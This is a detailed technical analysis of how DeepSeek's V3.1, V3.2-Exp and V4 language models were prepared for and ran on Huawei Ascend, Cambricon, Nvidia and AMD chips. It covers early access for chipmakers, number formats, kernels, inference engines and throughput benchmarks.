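DeepSeek released V3.1 about a week after the Financial Times report. In a comment under its announcement on the Chinese platform WeChat, it said that a number format used in the model, UE8M0 FP8, was designed for "the upcoming next-generation domestic chips", according to Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*. DeepSeek didn't name a chip or a manufacturer. The South China Morning Post noted that it also didn't specify whether the chips would be for training or inference.

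UE8M0 is a format for the scaling factor that a block of numbers shares. The name means that the factor has no sign, eight bits for the exponent and none for further digits, so it can only be a power of two. If the largest number in a block is 1,000 and the largest that FP8 can store is 448, an exact factor would be about 2.23. UE8M0 rounds this up to 4, so 1,000 becomes 250 before it is stored. This leaves the top of FP8's range unused, but the chip can apply the factor by changing an exponent, which takes simpler circuits than a full multiplication.

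This format is part of MXFP8, which the Open Compute Project, an industry group founded by Meta and other companies, defined in 2023, according to IT Services Circle's *What Is UE8M0 FP8 and Why It’s Boosting China’s Next‑Gen AI Chips*. On V3.1's download page, DeepSeek said it chose the format to ensure compatibility with this family of formats and didn't mention Chinese chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also support the format, so it isn't specifically Chinese.

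Analysts quoted by the South China Morning Post saw a new level of coordination between Chinese model developers and chipmakers. Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025) argues that investors had misunderstood the comment, and its title suggests that DeepSeek was pushing chipmakers to adopt FP8. Both readings are possible, and in either case DeepSeek seems to have known something about chips not yet on sale, but this doesn't show that the chipmakers had seen V3.1 in advance.

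There is also no clear record that the American companies had early access to V3.1. It has the same size and basic structure as V3, so existing software needed few changes. Nvidia put the model on its hosted service on 26 August, six days after the weights appeared (NVIDIA, 2025), but as with V4-Pro, that date doesn't show when Nvidia first received the model.

### V3.2-Exp on American and Chinese chips

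V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, is a better test because it introduced DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which an indexer like V4's selects 2,048 earlier tokens to attend to. Supporting it required new kernels and a new KV cache layout, which engineers could hardly have written and tested in a few hours.

The clearest sign of early access is in the launch post by vLLM, whose engineers wrote that they had tested their software on "a previous version of the model weights". They supported the model on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips from the first day, "in collaboration with NVIDIA", and named seven Nvidia employees among the contributors. Those employees must have known at least parts of the new design before release. The post doesn't show that Nvidia had the weights itself, since the vLLM team could have run the tests.

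AMD contributed to SGLang's support for DeepSeek-V3.2. In LMSYS's *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention* (2025), the SGLang team published commands for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and thanked Nvidia and AMD for providing machines for the development work. AMD lists one of the contributors, Wun-guo Huang, among its staff who had worked on V3, so it probably supplied engineers as well as machines.

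Huawei finished its adaptation on the evening of the release, according to Pandaily's *Huawei Ascend Achieves Zero-Day Adaptation for Alibaba Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B Model*. Cambricon announced first-day support in a statement reprinted in Elecfans' *寒武纪成功适配DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp模型* (2025). It had adapted the model quickly with Triton, then written faster fused kernels in its own language, BangC. Cambricon attributed its speed to years of software work and didn't mention early access. But Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Debuts ‘Sparse Attention’ Next-Generation AI Model* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had indicated it was working with Chinese chipmakers on the model, so at least some of them likely had early access.

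The published setups differed a good deal:

| Chips | Engine | Chips in the published setup | Limits at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | vLLM, SGLang | 8 | vLLM had a bug in dividing the experts among chips |
| AMD MI350X and MI355X | SGLang | 8 | No support in the main vLLM engine yet |
| Huawei Ascend | SGLang, vLLM-Ascend | 16 | SGLang's setup used 8-bit integers and no prefix caching |
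| Cambricon | vLLM-MLU | 32 | No prefix caching, and requests limited to 40,000 tokens |

The number of chips depends on their memory as well as the quality of the software, so it doesn't measure speed. But Nvidia's position was strong. On the model's download page, DeepSeek listed software for Nvidia, AMD and Ascend chips side by side and recommended its CUDA kernels for high performance. It also published versions of the kernels in TileLang, a language that makes kernels easier to read and to move between chips. The SGLang setup for AMD used TileLang to process prompts.

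Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* (2025) describes the launch as a shift towards running leading models on Chinese chips instead of relying on Nvidia's software. The article is right that DeepSeek paid more attention to Chinese chips, including those of a third company, Hygon, but it overstates the move away from Nvidia. Nvidia's engineers had helped prepare the launch, and its chips could use DeepSeek's fastest kernels.

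### A further step and a new exclusion

DeepSeek's months of work with Chinese chipmakers on V4 continued and deepened their earlier cooperation. The company had recommended Huawei's software since V3, reportedly had Huawei engineers in its office in 2025, and launched V3.2-Exp with same-day support from Huawei and Cambricon.

Leaving out Nvidia and AMD was new. Both companies had helped prepare for V3.2-Exp five months before the Reuters report, and there is no sign in the record of the four earlier launches that DeepSeek deliberately excluded either of them. The Chinese firms, which had been ready for V3.2-Exp on the same day as their American competitors, reportedly had several weeks of early access to V4 to themselves.

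The change was probably greatest for AMD, because DeepSeek had publicly credited it as a partner on V3. The best evidence that Nvidia had access to a model before its release is vLLM's work on V3.2-Exp, and DeepSeek may never have sent Nvidia a model directly. If so, DeepSeek could have withheld V4 from Nvidia just by not letting inference-engine teams such as vLLM's involve Nvidia's engineers.

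## What Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers did with the head start

Huawei had V4 running on its Ascend processors on release day. It announced that its entire line of Ascend SuperNodes, large machines that link many processors, was "fully adapted" to the model. It also said inference had "significantly improved" because it had worked closely with DeepSeek before the release, according to the South China Morning Post. This effectively confirmed that Huawei had early access, but not for how long or whether Nvidia and AMD had any.

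*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, is the most detailed outside account of Huawei's work. It examines the code of Huawei's CANN software, the optimisation guide Huawei released on launch day, and a trace, which is a record of the operations a chip ran and when.

### The Ascend 950

The trace comes from the Ascend 950, codenamed "David" in the CANN code. Each chip combines two dies, separate pieces of silicon that share one pool of memory. Huawei makes two versions by packaging the same dies with different memory. The cheaper 950PR is for prefill (reading the prompt) and recommendation systems. The 950DT has faster memory and is for decoding and training.

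Spheron (2026), a company that rents out GPUs, lists memory speeds of 1.4 terabytes per second for Huawei's 950PR, 4 for its 950DT and 8 for Nvidia's B200. To write one token for one user, a chip has to read all the model's active weights from memory. V4-Flash has 13 billion active weights, which take up about 6.5 gigabytes at four bits each. If a single chip held the whole model, reading them would take about 4.6 milliseconds on the 950PR, 1.6 on the 950DT and 0.8 on the B200. Real systems spread the model over several chips and serve many users at once, so these figures don't predict actual speeds, but they show why Huawei made a separate version for decoding.

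Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which the 950 does on its matrix cores. Its vector cores handle smaller steps, such as activation functions and conversions between number formats. The two kinds of core can run separate programs at the same time, so a vector core doesn't have to control a matrix core by sending it messages.

Each chip also has small general-purpose processors, called AI CPUs, for work with many branches, which suits neither the matrix nor the vector cores. Doing this work on the chip avoids a slow round trip to the server's main processor. A dedicated communication engine exchanges data with other chips. It can read numbers from another chip's memory, add them up and store the result locally without taking time from those cores. On older Ascend chips, the AI CPUs helped organise this traffic.

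Shan and Patel found many variants of both versions of the 950, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Some may exist only for simulation or testing. Others probably exist because only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, and Huawei pairs weaker dies with weaker memory. These differences may explain why published figures for the 950DT disagree. Huawei promised 2,000 trillion FP4 operations per second in a keynote, but a later comparison of official specifications lists 1,560 trillion.

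The 950PR that Shan and Patel tested in October had 28 matrix cores and 56 vector cores. They measured how long a simple memory read took while many copies of a small program ran at once. It took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies, 182 with 56, and 391 with 64, probably because the last eight copies had no free vector core and had to wait for a second round. An engineer writing a kernel for this chip would therefore avoid dividing the work into 64 equal parts, and the best division would change on a variant with more cores. Such details are hard to learn without time on the hardware.

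### How the chip produces a token

The trace covers three decoding steps. The SemiAnalysis article calls the model V4-Pro in the trace's heading but V4-Flash in the text. Huawei split the experts and the users' requests across 16 linked processes, normally one per chip.

Each step includes some scheduling, because the texts that a chip handles together can differ greatly in length and attention takes longer for long ones. If one user has sent 100,000 tokens and another 500, giving each user the same number of cores would leave some cores idle. Once per step, the AI CPUs use the current lengths to assign parts of the texts to cores, and the attention kernels in every layer reuse that plan. Software for other chips often does similar planning on the server's main processor. In Huawei's version, the planning took a tiny fraction of the step and ran entirely alongside other work, so it added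 no visible delay. Shan and colleagues expect the planning to matter more with very long texts.

Within each layer, CANN divides the operations into streams, which are queues that can run at the same time when the chip has free cores. In attention, preparing the query, compressing the cache and running the indexer partly overlap. In the layers that compress the cache 4 to 1, the compression can run entirely alongside other work, adding no time. Huawei's engineers set how many matrix and vector cores each job may use, because jobs competing for the same cores can slow each other down.

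The tokens then go to the experts. V4 chooses among its "routed" experts for each token, and it also has a shared expert that processes every token. The shared expert doesn't require chips to exchange data, so the chip can finish running it while the routed experts are still running.

Huawei handles the exchange with two kernels that merge communication with computing. One sends tokens to the chips that hold their experts, and the other collects and combines the results. With separate kernels, the chip would have to finish one job before starting the next. Huawei introduced this class of kernels in 2024, so its engineers could build on existing software.

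At the end of the step, the chip turns the last layer's result into a score for each possible next token. CANN runs this scoring and parts of the last two layers on a separate stream. Shan and colleagues think this lets the software treat the main part of the step as finished while the rest is still running.

Running computation and communication at the same time is standard on most chips, so the trace is evidence that Huawei had thoroughly applied the usual methods to a new and difficult design by launch day. It doesn't show that the result was fast, because a slow chip can also overlap the two well.

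Huawei's published benchmarks also need some conversion. V4 predicts tokens ahead, so one decoding step may produce several, depending on the text. Huawei reports the time per step and leaves users to apply their own average. If a step takes 20 milliseconds, an average of three tokens per step gives the user 150 tokens per second, while less accurate predictions that average 2.5 give 125. Shan and colleagues praised this way of reporting because a single figure in tokens per second would hide the assumption about how many predictions were correct.

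### What was ready on 24 April

Shan and colleagues concluded that Huawei's Ascend chips had working, optimised software for V4 on release day. According to them, DeepSeek had also used Huawei chips since that day to serve part of its official API, the paid service through which programs use its models. They counted only two software stacks that supported V4 on release day, Huawei's CANN and Nvidia's CUDA, and wrote that only CUDA had worked on the first day for V3 and R1.

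This count defines Day-0 support more strictly than usual. DeepSeek and AMD both announced first-day support for V3 on AMD's chips, so SemiAnalysis seems to have required software good enough for practical use. It also seems to have considered only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. But Huawei has clearly made progress since V3, when its engine apparently couldn't run the model in FP8.

On release day, most customers could not use the Ascend 950DT, the chip in the trace. The South China Morning Post expected both the 950PR and the 950DT to be available by the end of the year. In June, Huawei announced that it would install the 950DT in its cloud service in August instead of the fourth quarter, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). Huawei's engineers therefore probably prepared V4 on early samples of the 950DT, and DeepSeek's first customers on Ascend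 probably used the 950PR or older chips.

Older Ascend chips can run V4 with some changes. The previous-generation Ascend 910C has no native support for FP8, so DeepSeek has run its models on it in INT8, an 8-bit whole-number format, according to Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. SGLang also recommends INT8 for V4-Flash on Huawei's older A3 machines, using eight or 16 cards with a target of 50 milliseconds per token, or 20 tokens per second for each user. Converting the model to INT8 loses the memory savings of V4's FP4 experts. V4-Flash then takes up about 280 gigabytes, and the software company Alauda ran it on 16 Ascend 910B3 cards in two servers, according to its *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*.

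V4-Pro needs much more memory than V4-Flash. At one byte per weight, it would fill about 1,600 gigabytes, or at least 25 cards with 64 gigabytes each, with no room left for users' caches. V4-Flash needs only five cards. The two models use the same kinds of layers, but their dimensions differ, so a kernel tuned for one may need changes for the other. A chipmaker that announces support for V4 after running only Flash has therefore done something easier than running Pro.

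Much of the detailed evidence for Ascend concerns Flash, including the SemiAnalysis trace and the instructions for older chips. Huawei's launch statement didn't distinguish between Flash and Pro. The vLLM-Ascend project's guide describes running Pro on one server or several, using a version with 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate results. The guide uses the final version of the model from August, so it is good evidence that Pro runs on Ascend but not that it did in April.

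Other Chinese chipmakers also prepared for V4. Cambricon published code for running it through vLLM, which allows outsiders to inspect its work. Hygon and Moore Threads were among the others that reported support. These were the companies' own claims, and there seem to be no outside measurements of V4 on their chips from that week. Working code doesn't establish how fast a model runs, as Cambricon's launch of V3.2-Exp with 32 chips and shorter requests had shown.

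Some popular figures about the port are even weaker, as they seem to have no first-hand source. Blog posts have credited DeepSeek with rewriting more than 200 core CUDA operators for Huawei's stack, and other accounts measure the work in person-years. Reuters' summary of The Information's report, which describes several months of joint work with Huawei and Cambricon, gives no such numbers. A count of operators would also mean little by itself, since one fused kernel can replace dozens of small operations.

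The claim that DeepSeek delayed V4 to finish the port also has no known first-hand source. The timing fits, because V4 was late and the companies were working on the Ascend software in the same months. But the delay could have had other causes, and neither company seems to have given this one.

### Scarce chips and the price of V4-Pro

At launch, DeepSeek warned that V4's throughput would be limited until the second half of the year and said the price of V4-Pro would fall once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume. DeepSeek didn't have enough chips to serve V4-Pro, the larger model, cheaply to everyone.

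A leaked transcript of a July 2026 session with investors, held during DeepSeek's first institutional fundraising round, gives an idea of the shortage. According to the transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had access to about 16,000 Huawei processors, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham modelled the hardware and estimated that such a fleet could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day if it ran only V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if it ran mostly V4-Flash. If these estimates are roughly right, each chip could process about three and a half times as many tokens with Flash, which gave DeepSeek a strong reason to steer customers towards the smaller model.

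TrendForce reported in June that V4 was already running on the Ascend 950 platform and that DeepSeek would probably be among the first companies to use the 950DT. In December DeepSeek said its 950DT machines were handling large amounts of customer traffic.

It is less clear whether V4-Pro became cheaper as a result. Its final version came out around the time the 950DT was due in Huawei's cloud, but DeepSeek began phasing the model out four weeks later. No public account seems to attribute a cut in V4-Pro's price to the new Ascend supply. Users of V4-Pro's replacement, V4.1-Flash, seem to have benefited most from the extra chips.

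### DeepSeek's software for Ascend

On release day, outside developers who wanted to run V4 on Ascend depended largely on Huawei's software. That changed on 30 September, when DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of the tools it uses. Shan and Patel list them as TileLang, DeepGEMM, DeepEP, TileKernels, FlashMLA and DeepSelect.

TileLang, the language in which DeepSeek writes many of its kernels, is a separate open-source project, while the other five tools are DeepSeek's own. DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, FlashMLA calculates sparse attention, and DeepEP moves tokens between experts on different chips. Each of the six Ascend tools has a counterpart in DeepSeek's earlier open-source work for Nvidia chips, according to *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald.

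DeepSeek improved FlashMLA and DeepEP again in late November. FlashMLA, the attention kernel, used 98.5 percent of the chip's computing power when processing prompts and 86.1 percent when generating answers. With DeepEP, communication between chips in groups of eight to 32 reached 90 to 95 percent of the hardware's physical limit.

DeepSeek lists FlashMLA's speed on the Ascend 950 as 425 trillion operations per second for prompts and 372 for answers, compared with 1,350 and 1,024 on Nvidia's B200. The Ascend chip is therefore about 31 percent as fast as the B200 for prompts and 36 percent as fast for answers. The kernel for prompts already uses almost all of the Ascend chip's capacity, so rewriting it again could gain very little. For this part of the model, the remaining gap is mostly due to hardware rather than software.

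Fast kernels still need an inference engine. DeepSeek released its own, DeepInfer, on 20 October, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). 卜 writes in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* that the company uses DeepInfer to process prompts on ordinary eight-chip servers and generate answers on larger machines with 64 to 128 chips, and that it adjusts the balance between the two groups automatically as traffic changes.

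DeepInfer saves work mainly through prefix caching, which reuses stored results when, for example, a user continues an earlier conversation. DeepSeek keeps the compressed cache entries for three days for AI agents and seven days for chatbots, in a storage system of about 100 pebibytes (about 113 million gigabytes). It keeps the sliding window of recent tokens only in the servers' memory, for about 180 seconds. If the window is gone, DeepInfer recomputes only the last 128 tokens, compared with the roughly 8,000 tokens of extra work that Together AI described for V4 when its engine saved no windows.

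Another part of DeepInfer decides how many guessed tokens to check, choosing fewer when the guesses look unreliable. DeepSeek found that this raised throughput by 6 percent compared with always checking five.

In October DeepSeek reported that one cluster running V4.1-Flash processed 155 trillion tokens a day. That total almost certainly includes text loaded from the cache, which would explain why it is so much larger than Cunningham's July estimate that customers of DeepSeek's API and business products used 3 to 10 trillion. If 97.2 percent of the tokens came from the cache, the rate DeepSeek later measured on Ascend, the cluster had to compute only about 4.3 trillion a day.

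### Running a real service on Ascend

On 1 December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips for its own customers. Alongside the code, it released figures from two hours of operation, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives the fullest list of these figures, and 赵 adds the slower response times.

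| Measurement on the Ascend 950DT | Result |
|---|---|
| Average length of the input | 98,440 tokens |
| Share of the input already in the cache | 97.2 percent |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds |
| Wait that 90 percent of requests stayed within | 459 milliseconds |
| Speed of one answer | 137.9 tokens per second |
| New input read per chip at full load | 26,030 tokens per second |
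| Input handled per chip, including cached text | 929,600 tokens per second |
| Revenue per chip at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan per hour |

The figure of 138 tokens per second is the speed of one answer. The headline in 凤凰网科技 describes it as the output of a single card, but a chip generates many answers at once, so its total output is higher.

The wait of 277 milliseconds is short for an input of nearly 100,000 tokens, mostly because 97.2 percent of the input was already cached. The chips had to read only about 2,760 new tokens for an average request, which would take a single chip about a tenth of a second at 26,030 tokens per second. A new document of the same total length would have nothing in the cache and would take that chip almost four seconds. The figures are therefore more representative of an agent that keeps returning to the same long history than of a person who asks about a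 new book.

DeepSeek described the service as among the best in the world for low latency and cost, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. DeepSeek chose the two-hour period and took the measurements itself. The evidence is still stronger than a laboratory benchmark would be, because paying customers were using the system and other companies with the same hardware can use the published code to try to reproduce the result.

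The revenue figure attracted attention because DeepSeek also gave a figure of 318.1 yuan per hour for a competing chip. It didn't name the chip, but 赵 thinks it was Nvidia's B200 or GB200, since DeepInfer supports that generation. If so, an Ascend chip would bring in about 37 percent as much revenue as its Nvidia competitor. These revenue figures don't subtract the cost of the chips or their electricity. If DeepSeek calculated both figures with the same prices, the ratio mostly reflects how many tokens each chip can process.

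### Ascend and Nvidia under the same conditions

There seem to be no published outside measurements of V4's speed on Ascend from launch week. Shan and colleagues had some figures but saved them for a later comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200. The best like-for-like evidence is a set of charts that DeepSeek published with DeepInfer, showing V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950DT and the B200. The values in *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, are approximate because a contributor read them off those charts.

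On paper, the B200 can do 5.6 times as many FP8 operations per second as the 950DT (4,500 trillion against 804 trillion), and its memory is twice as fast. In the test of reading prompts, the 950DT handled 29,900 to 31,900 tokens per second and the B200 79,500 to 87,500, depending on how many tokens the chip processed at once. The 950DT was about 37 percent as fast throughout, though it has only 18 percent as much computing power. The contributor attributes the smaller gap to the B200 not using all of its computing power in this work, partly because DeepSeek chose settings that reduce waiting and communication.

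The gap in writing answers depends on how many people use each chip. Both tests spread the experts over 64 chips and used texts of about 130,000 tokens. The system guessed three tokens ahead, with 75 percent of the guesses accepted. Dividing each chip's throughput by the number of users gives the approximate speed that each user sees:

| Users per chip | Ascend 950DT, tokens per second | Speed per user | B200, tokens per second | Speed per user | Ascend throughput as a share of B200 |
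|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 340 | 2,900 | 360 | 93 percent |
| 16 | 4,700 | 290 | 5,600 | 350 | 84 percent |
| 32 | 6,800 | 210 | 10,500 | 330 | 65 percent |
| 64 | 8,400 | 130 | 17,900 | 280 | 47 percent |
| 128 | 9,150 | 70 | 23,800 | 190 | 38 percent |
| 256 | 9,900 | 40 | 27,600 | 110 | 36 percent |

The Ascend chip almost matches the B200 with eight users per chip, but hardly any company would run a large service this way, because so few users would have to pay for each chip. 钛媒体 compares the chart with the 138 tokens per second of DeepSeek's real service and concludes that the service probably runs at about 64 users per chip. At that load, the Ascend chip reaches 47 percent of the B200's throughput.

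Even 47 percent overstates Ascend's performance relative to the B200. At 64 users per chip, each person on the B200 gets answers more than twice as fast, so an operator could put more users on it and still match Ascend's speed for each of them. At 138 tokens per second per user, linear interpolation between the points in the table gives about 8,300 tokens per second for the Ascend chip and about 26,000 for the B200, which puts Ascend at 32 percent of the B200's output. At other speeds that both chips can reach, the share stays between about 28 and 32 percent. On this measure, a company would need three or four Ascend chips to replace one B200.

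Cunningham reached a similar estimate, calculating that a GB300, a newer Nvidia chip, has 2.9 to 3.3 times the inference throughput of a 950DT, and considered Liang's ratio of four to one reasonable for planning. Cunningham also found that the two chips use about the same energy per token. Producing the same text on Huawei chips would therefore require more chips, space and networking equipment, but not necessarily more electricity.

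The Chinese developer MiniMax said its M4 model reached 1,589 tokens per second per chip on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and that this matched rival models on the GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). M4 can move its KV cache to solid-state drives to make up for the chip's limited memory. But MiniMax compared different models on different chips, so a more efficient model could explain the result even if the Huawei chip is much slower.

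## How V4 ran on Nvidia and AMD chips at launch

Any harm to Nvidia and AMD from DeepSeek's decision to withhold V4 should have been visible on release day. Nvidia's chips ran V4-Pro well from the start, but AMD's MI355X at first gave each user only one or two tokens per second. AMD's engineers needed about a week to make the model usable and a month to make it reasonably fast.

### Why Nvidia's chips were ready

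Two open-source inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, supported V4-Pro on Nvidia chips as soon as DeepSeek published it. Shan and colleagues found that most of the recipes for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips worked without major problems. The engines' developers have founded their own companies, Inferact for vLLM and RadixArk for SGLang, and neither engine belongs to a chipmaker.

Users needed special launch versions of their inference software to run V4. The vLLM project told users to download a software image built for V4 instead of its normal release. SGLang's standard code, or main branch, couldn't run V4-Pro on Nvidia's Blackwell chips or on AMD chips at launch, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*. Engineers who say that V4 "worked out of the box" on Nvidia chips are referring to these launch versions.

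The SGLang and vLLM teams probably both had early access to V4. In LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, published on 25 April, the SGLang developers thank DeepSeek for "the model and the Day-0 collaboration". The vLLM team thanks DeepSeek's leadership for its "trust and support". Neither team discloses when it received the weights, but the SGLang developers could hardly have done all their work in a day. They had built a new prefix-caching system and cut the time needed to choose the most relevant cache entries from over 100 microseconds to about 15. They had also trained V4-Flash further on 32 Nvidia GB300 chips.

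The engine teams did most of this work on Nvidia hardware. RadixArk supplied the SGLang developers with several generations of Nvidia chips. vLLM's first version "mainly targets NVIDIA GPUs", and separate plug-ins add support for Huawei's and Cambricon's chips. The engine teams therefore seem to have used their early access to get V4 running on Nvidia's chips, even if DeepSeek gave Nvidia itself no access.

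DeepSeek's own software also helped, because Nvidia's staff didn't need to write the most difficult kernels for V4. DeepSeek had already written them for its own use. Its attention library, FlashMLA, had a new version for V4 that ran on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, and SGLang included it. DeepSeek tested its fused kernel for the experts on Huawei chips as well, but released only a version for Nvidia's CUDA. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, its engineers also compared kernels written in TileLang bit for bit with hand-written CUDA ones.

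LMSYS's engine ran V4 quickly for a single user. On Nvidia's B200 chips, LMSYS measured 199 tokens per second with a text of 4,000 tokens and 180 with one of 900,000. A rival engine, apparently vLLM, did not answer prompts of 200,000 tokens or more before the test timed out. LMSYS was comparing its own product with a competitor's and acknowledged that it might have missed a better setting.

### Whether Nvidia or AMD saw V4 before release

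The Reuters report covered the period up to 25 February, so DeepSeek could still have given Nvidia access in the following eight weeks. The Next Web wrote on release day that neither Nvidia nor AMD had received early access, but it may only have been repeating the February report.

Nvidia lists the same release date for its hosted version of V4 as for the weights on Hugging Face. It also had a NIM package available for business customers that day, and it dates its packaged copy of the weights to 24 April. This isn't strong evidence that Nvidia had early access, because it could have downloaded the weights and launch images once they were public and started a service within hours.

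In its launch article, Nvidia doesn't mention working with DeepSeek before V4's release. It cites tests by SemiAnalysis for its headline speed, and it used vLLM's public recipe for a chart of performance on its B300 chips. Nvidia promised that optimised kernels would follow. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, by contrast, it had its own kernels ready on the first day.

The acknowledgements also changed. vLLM had credited Nvidia's engineers for work on V3.2-Exp but credits only Inferact and DeepSeek for V4. SGLang's developers thanked RadixArk for machines this time instead of Nvidia and AMD. After the release, Nvidia's engineers published a list of SGLang improvements for each block of V4's design. It includes basic work, such as merging small operations, that a chipmaker with several weeks of access would probably have finished already.

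LMSYS lists Hai Xiao among the direct contributors to SGLang's V4 launch, and *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) identifies Hai Xiao as the head of AMD's distributed-inference team. If this is the same person, at least one AMD engineer was involved by 25 April. He may have joined only after the release, though. AMD's recipe on that date was unfinished and relied on slow general-purpose code, which engineers could have put together in a day.

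Overall, the evidence fits the Reuters report. DeepSeek probably didn't give Nvidia or AMD direct access before release, although individual engineers may have learned something through the engine projects.

### How InferenceX measures speed

Most of the speed measurements come from InferenceX, an open-source benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. In the main test, each request has an 8,192-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer. InferenceX runs the test with different numbers of simultaneous requests and records throughput and interactivity. It uses publicly available software and repeats the tests as the software improves, so its results show what a customer could have achieved on a given date.

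The prompts are random data, and each conversation has only one question and one answer. The test therefore provides little information about prefix caching or very long texts, two areas where V4's design should help most.

InferenceX's throughput figures also appear to include prompt tokens. On 25 April, for example, an AMD server with eight chips generated 2.43 tokens per second for each of eight users. That is about 2.4 tokens per second per chip, but InferenceX lists a throughput of 20.4. Counting the prompts would explain the difference, since each prompt is eight times as long as its answer.

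### Nvidia's results and the TensorRT-LLM fault

In the first tests, V4-Pro reached more than 150 tokens per second per user on the GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 Blackwell chips. At that speed, a 300-token answer takes two seconds. Nvidia said the rack produced 30 times as much output per watt as its older H200 chip at a similar speed per user. The H200 has no native support for FP4. A large rack also has its greatest advantage at high speeds per user, so the ratio would probably be smaller for slower services.

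The software for the rack was still basic. vLLM and Nvidia quickly produced a recipe that used separate chips for processing prompts and generating answers, and Shan and colleagues reproduced its results. When each user received output more slowly, throughput per chip was up to five times as high as on a B200 server.

Nvidia's own inference engine, TensorRT-LLM, did much worse. At first, it stopped with an error message when users tried to run V4-Pro, because its kernel for V4's hyper-connections worked only with a hidden size of 4,096. The hidden size is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside a model. V4-Flash has a hidden size of 4,096, and V4-Pro has one of 7,168.

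Nvidia's engineers removed the check that produced the message but didn't add support for the larger size. V4-Pro then started normally, but the kernel corrupted its internal data and the answers were invalid. A silent fault like this is worse than a crash because a customer may not notice it. Users could avoid the fault by switching off the fused kernel, which was on by default.

The faulty version stayed in place for more than a week. SemiAnalysis' staff traced the problem by the ninth day after release and wrote the fix themselves, which Nvidia took a few more days to approve. By June, TensorRT-LLM was faster than the open engines when each chip served many users, but it tended to be slower at higher interactivity.

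This fault is probably the clearest harm to Nvidia from having no early access. A single test of V4-Pro before release would have produced the error message, and Nvidia would have had time to fix the kernel. But carelessness also played a part, because Nvidia already had the public weights when its engineers removed the check. Few customers seem to have needed TensorRT-LLM at the time, since vLLM and SGLang both worked.

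Nvidia's chips ran V4 much faster over the next six weeks. On the GB300, throughput at about 50 tokens per second per user rose from about 2,200 tokens per second per chip at launch to 11,200 in June, according to an article by SGLang and Nvidia engineers on the website of PyTorch, a software framework. This fivefold gain overstates how much the same setup improved, because the model predicted several tokens ahead in the June test but not in the launch test. Throughput rose by a factor of 2.1 at 40 tokens per second per user when neither test used this kind of prediction, and by a factor of 2.6 at 80 tokens per second when both did.

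Some of the gain came from better kernels. One new option stored the numbers passing through the experts in four bits instead of eight, with little loss of accuracy. The engineers also changed how many chips processed prompts and how many generated answers. They estimated each chip's memory needs more accurately, which let it handle more requests.

V4's software on Nvidia chips had faults at launch, despite the engine teams' early work. V4-Pro sometimes produced invalid numbers on Blackwell chips. The engineers fixed this with a one-line change that converted a scaling factor to UE8M0, the format DeepSeek had linked to Chinese chips when it released V3.1. In one run, the fix also raised the share of guessed tokens that the model accepted from 57 to 70 percent.

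Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Slashes DeepSeek v4 Token Costs By Up To 5x*, reported on 30 June that tuning the software had cut the cost of each token to as little as a fifth of what it had been. This is probably the same improvement, measured by cost instead of throughput. If a chip costs the same per hour and handles five times as many tokens, each token costs a fifth as much.

The gain was smaller on the B200 with vLLM. At 50 tokens per second per user, throughput rose from about 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt on release day to almost 500,000 by 5 June. SemiAnalysis assumes each chip uses about 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre, so throughput per chip rose from roughly 650 to 1,085 tokens per second.

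### AMD's first day

LMSYS listed AMD among the supported hardware in its launch article, and V4-Pro ran on the MI355X through SGLang. But the chip couldn't run the original model, which stores its experts in FP4, so InferenceX had to test a version converted entirely to FP8. That version fits on an eight-chip server, but the chips have to read almost twice as much data for each token.

On 25 April, the server handled 20.4 tokens per second per chip with eight simultaneous requests. Each user received 2.43 tokens per second, so a 300-token answer took about two minutes. With 64 requests, throughput per chip rose to 67.4 tokens per second, but each user received less than one. Shan and colleagues called the model unusable at these speeds, which were well below normal reading speed.

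A rough calculation shows that the hardware wasn't the cause. In each decoding step, the server generates one token for each of the eight requests. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and each takes one byte in FP8, so one token needs 49 gigabytes of weights. Eight tokens would need 8 × 49 = 392 gigabytes if they had no weights in common, but the server reads less than that because all tokens share some of the weights.

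Each MI355X can read 8 terabytes per second from its memory, so the whole server can read 64. At that rate, reading 392 gigabytes takes about 6 milliseconds. The measured step took 411 milliseconds, almost 70 times as long. The chips also had to read the KV cache, exchange data and process new prompts, but by 21 May better software had cut the time for all of this to 24 milliseconds per step on the same hardware. The change to FP4 could explain at most a factor of about two of that speedup.

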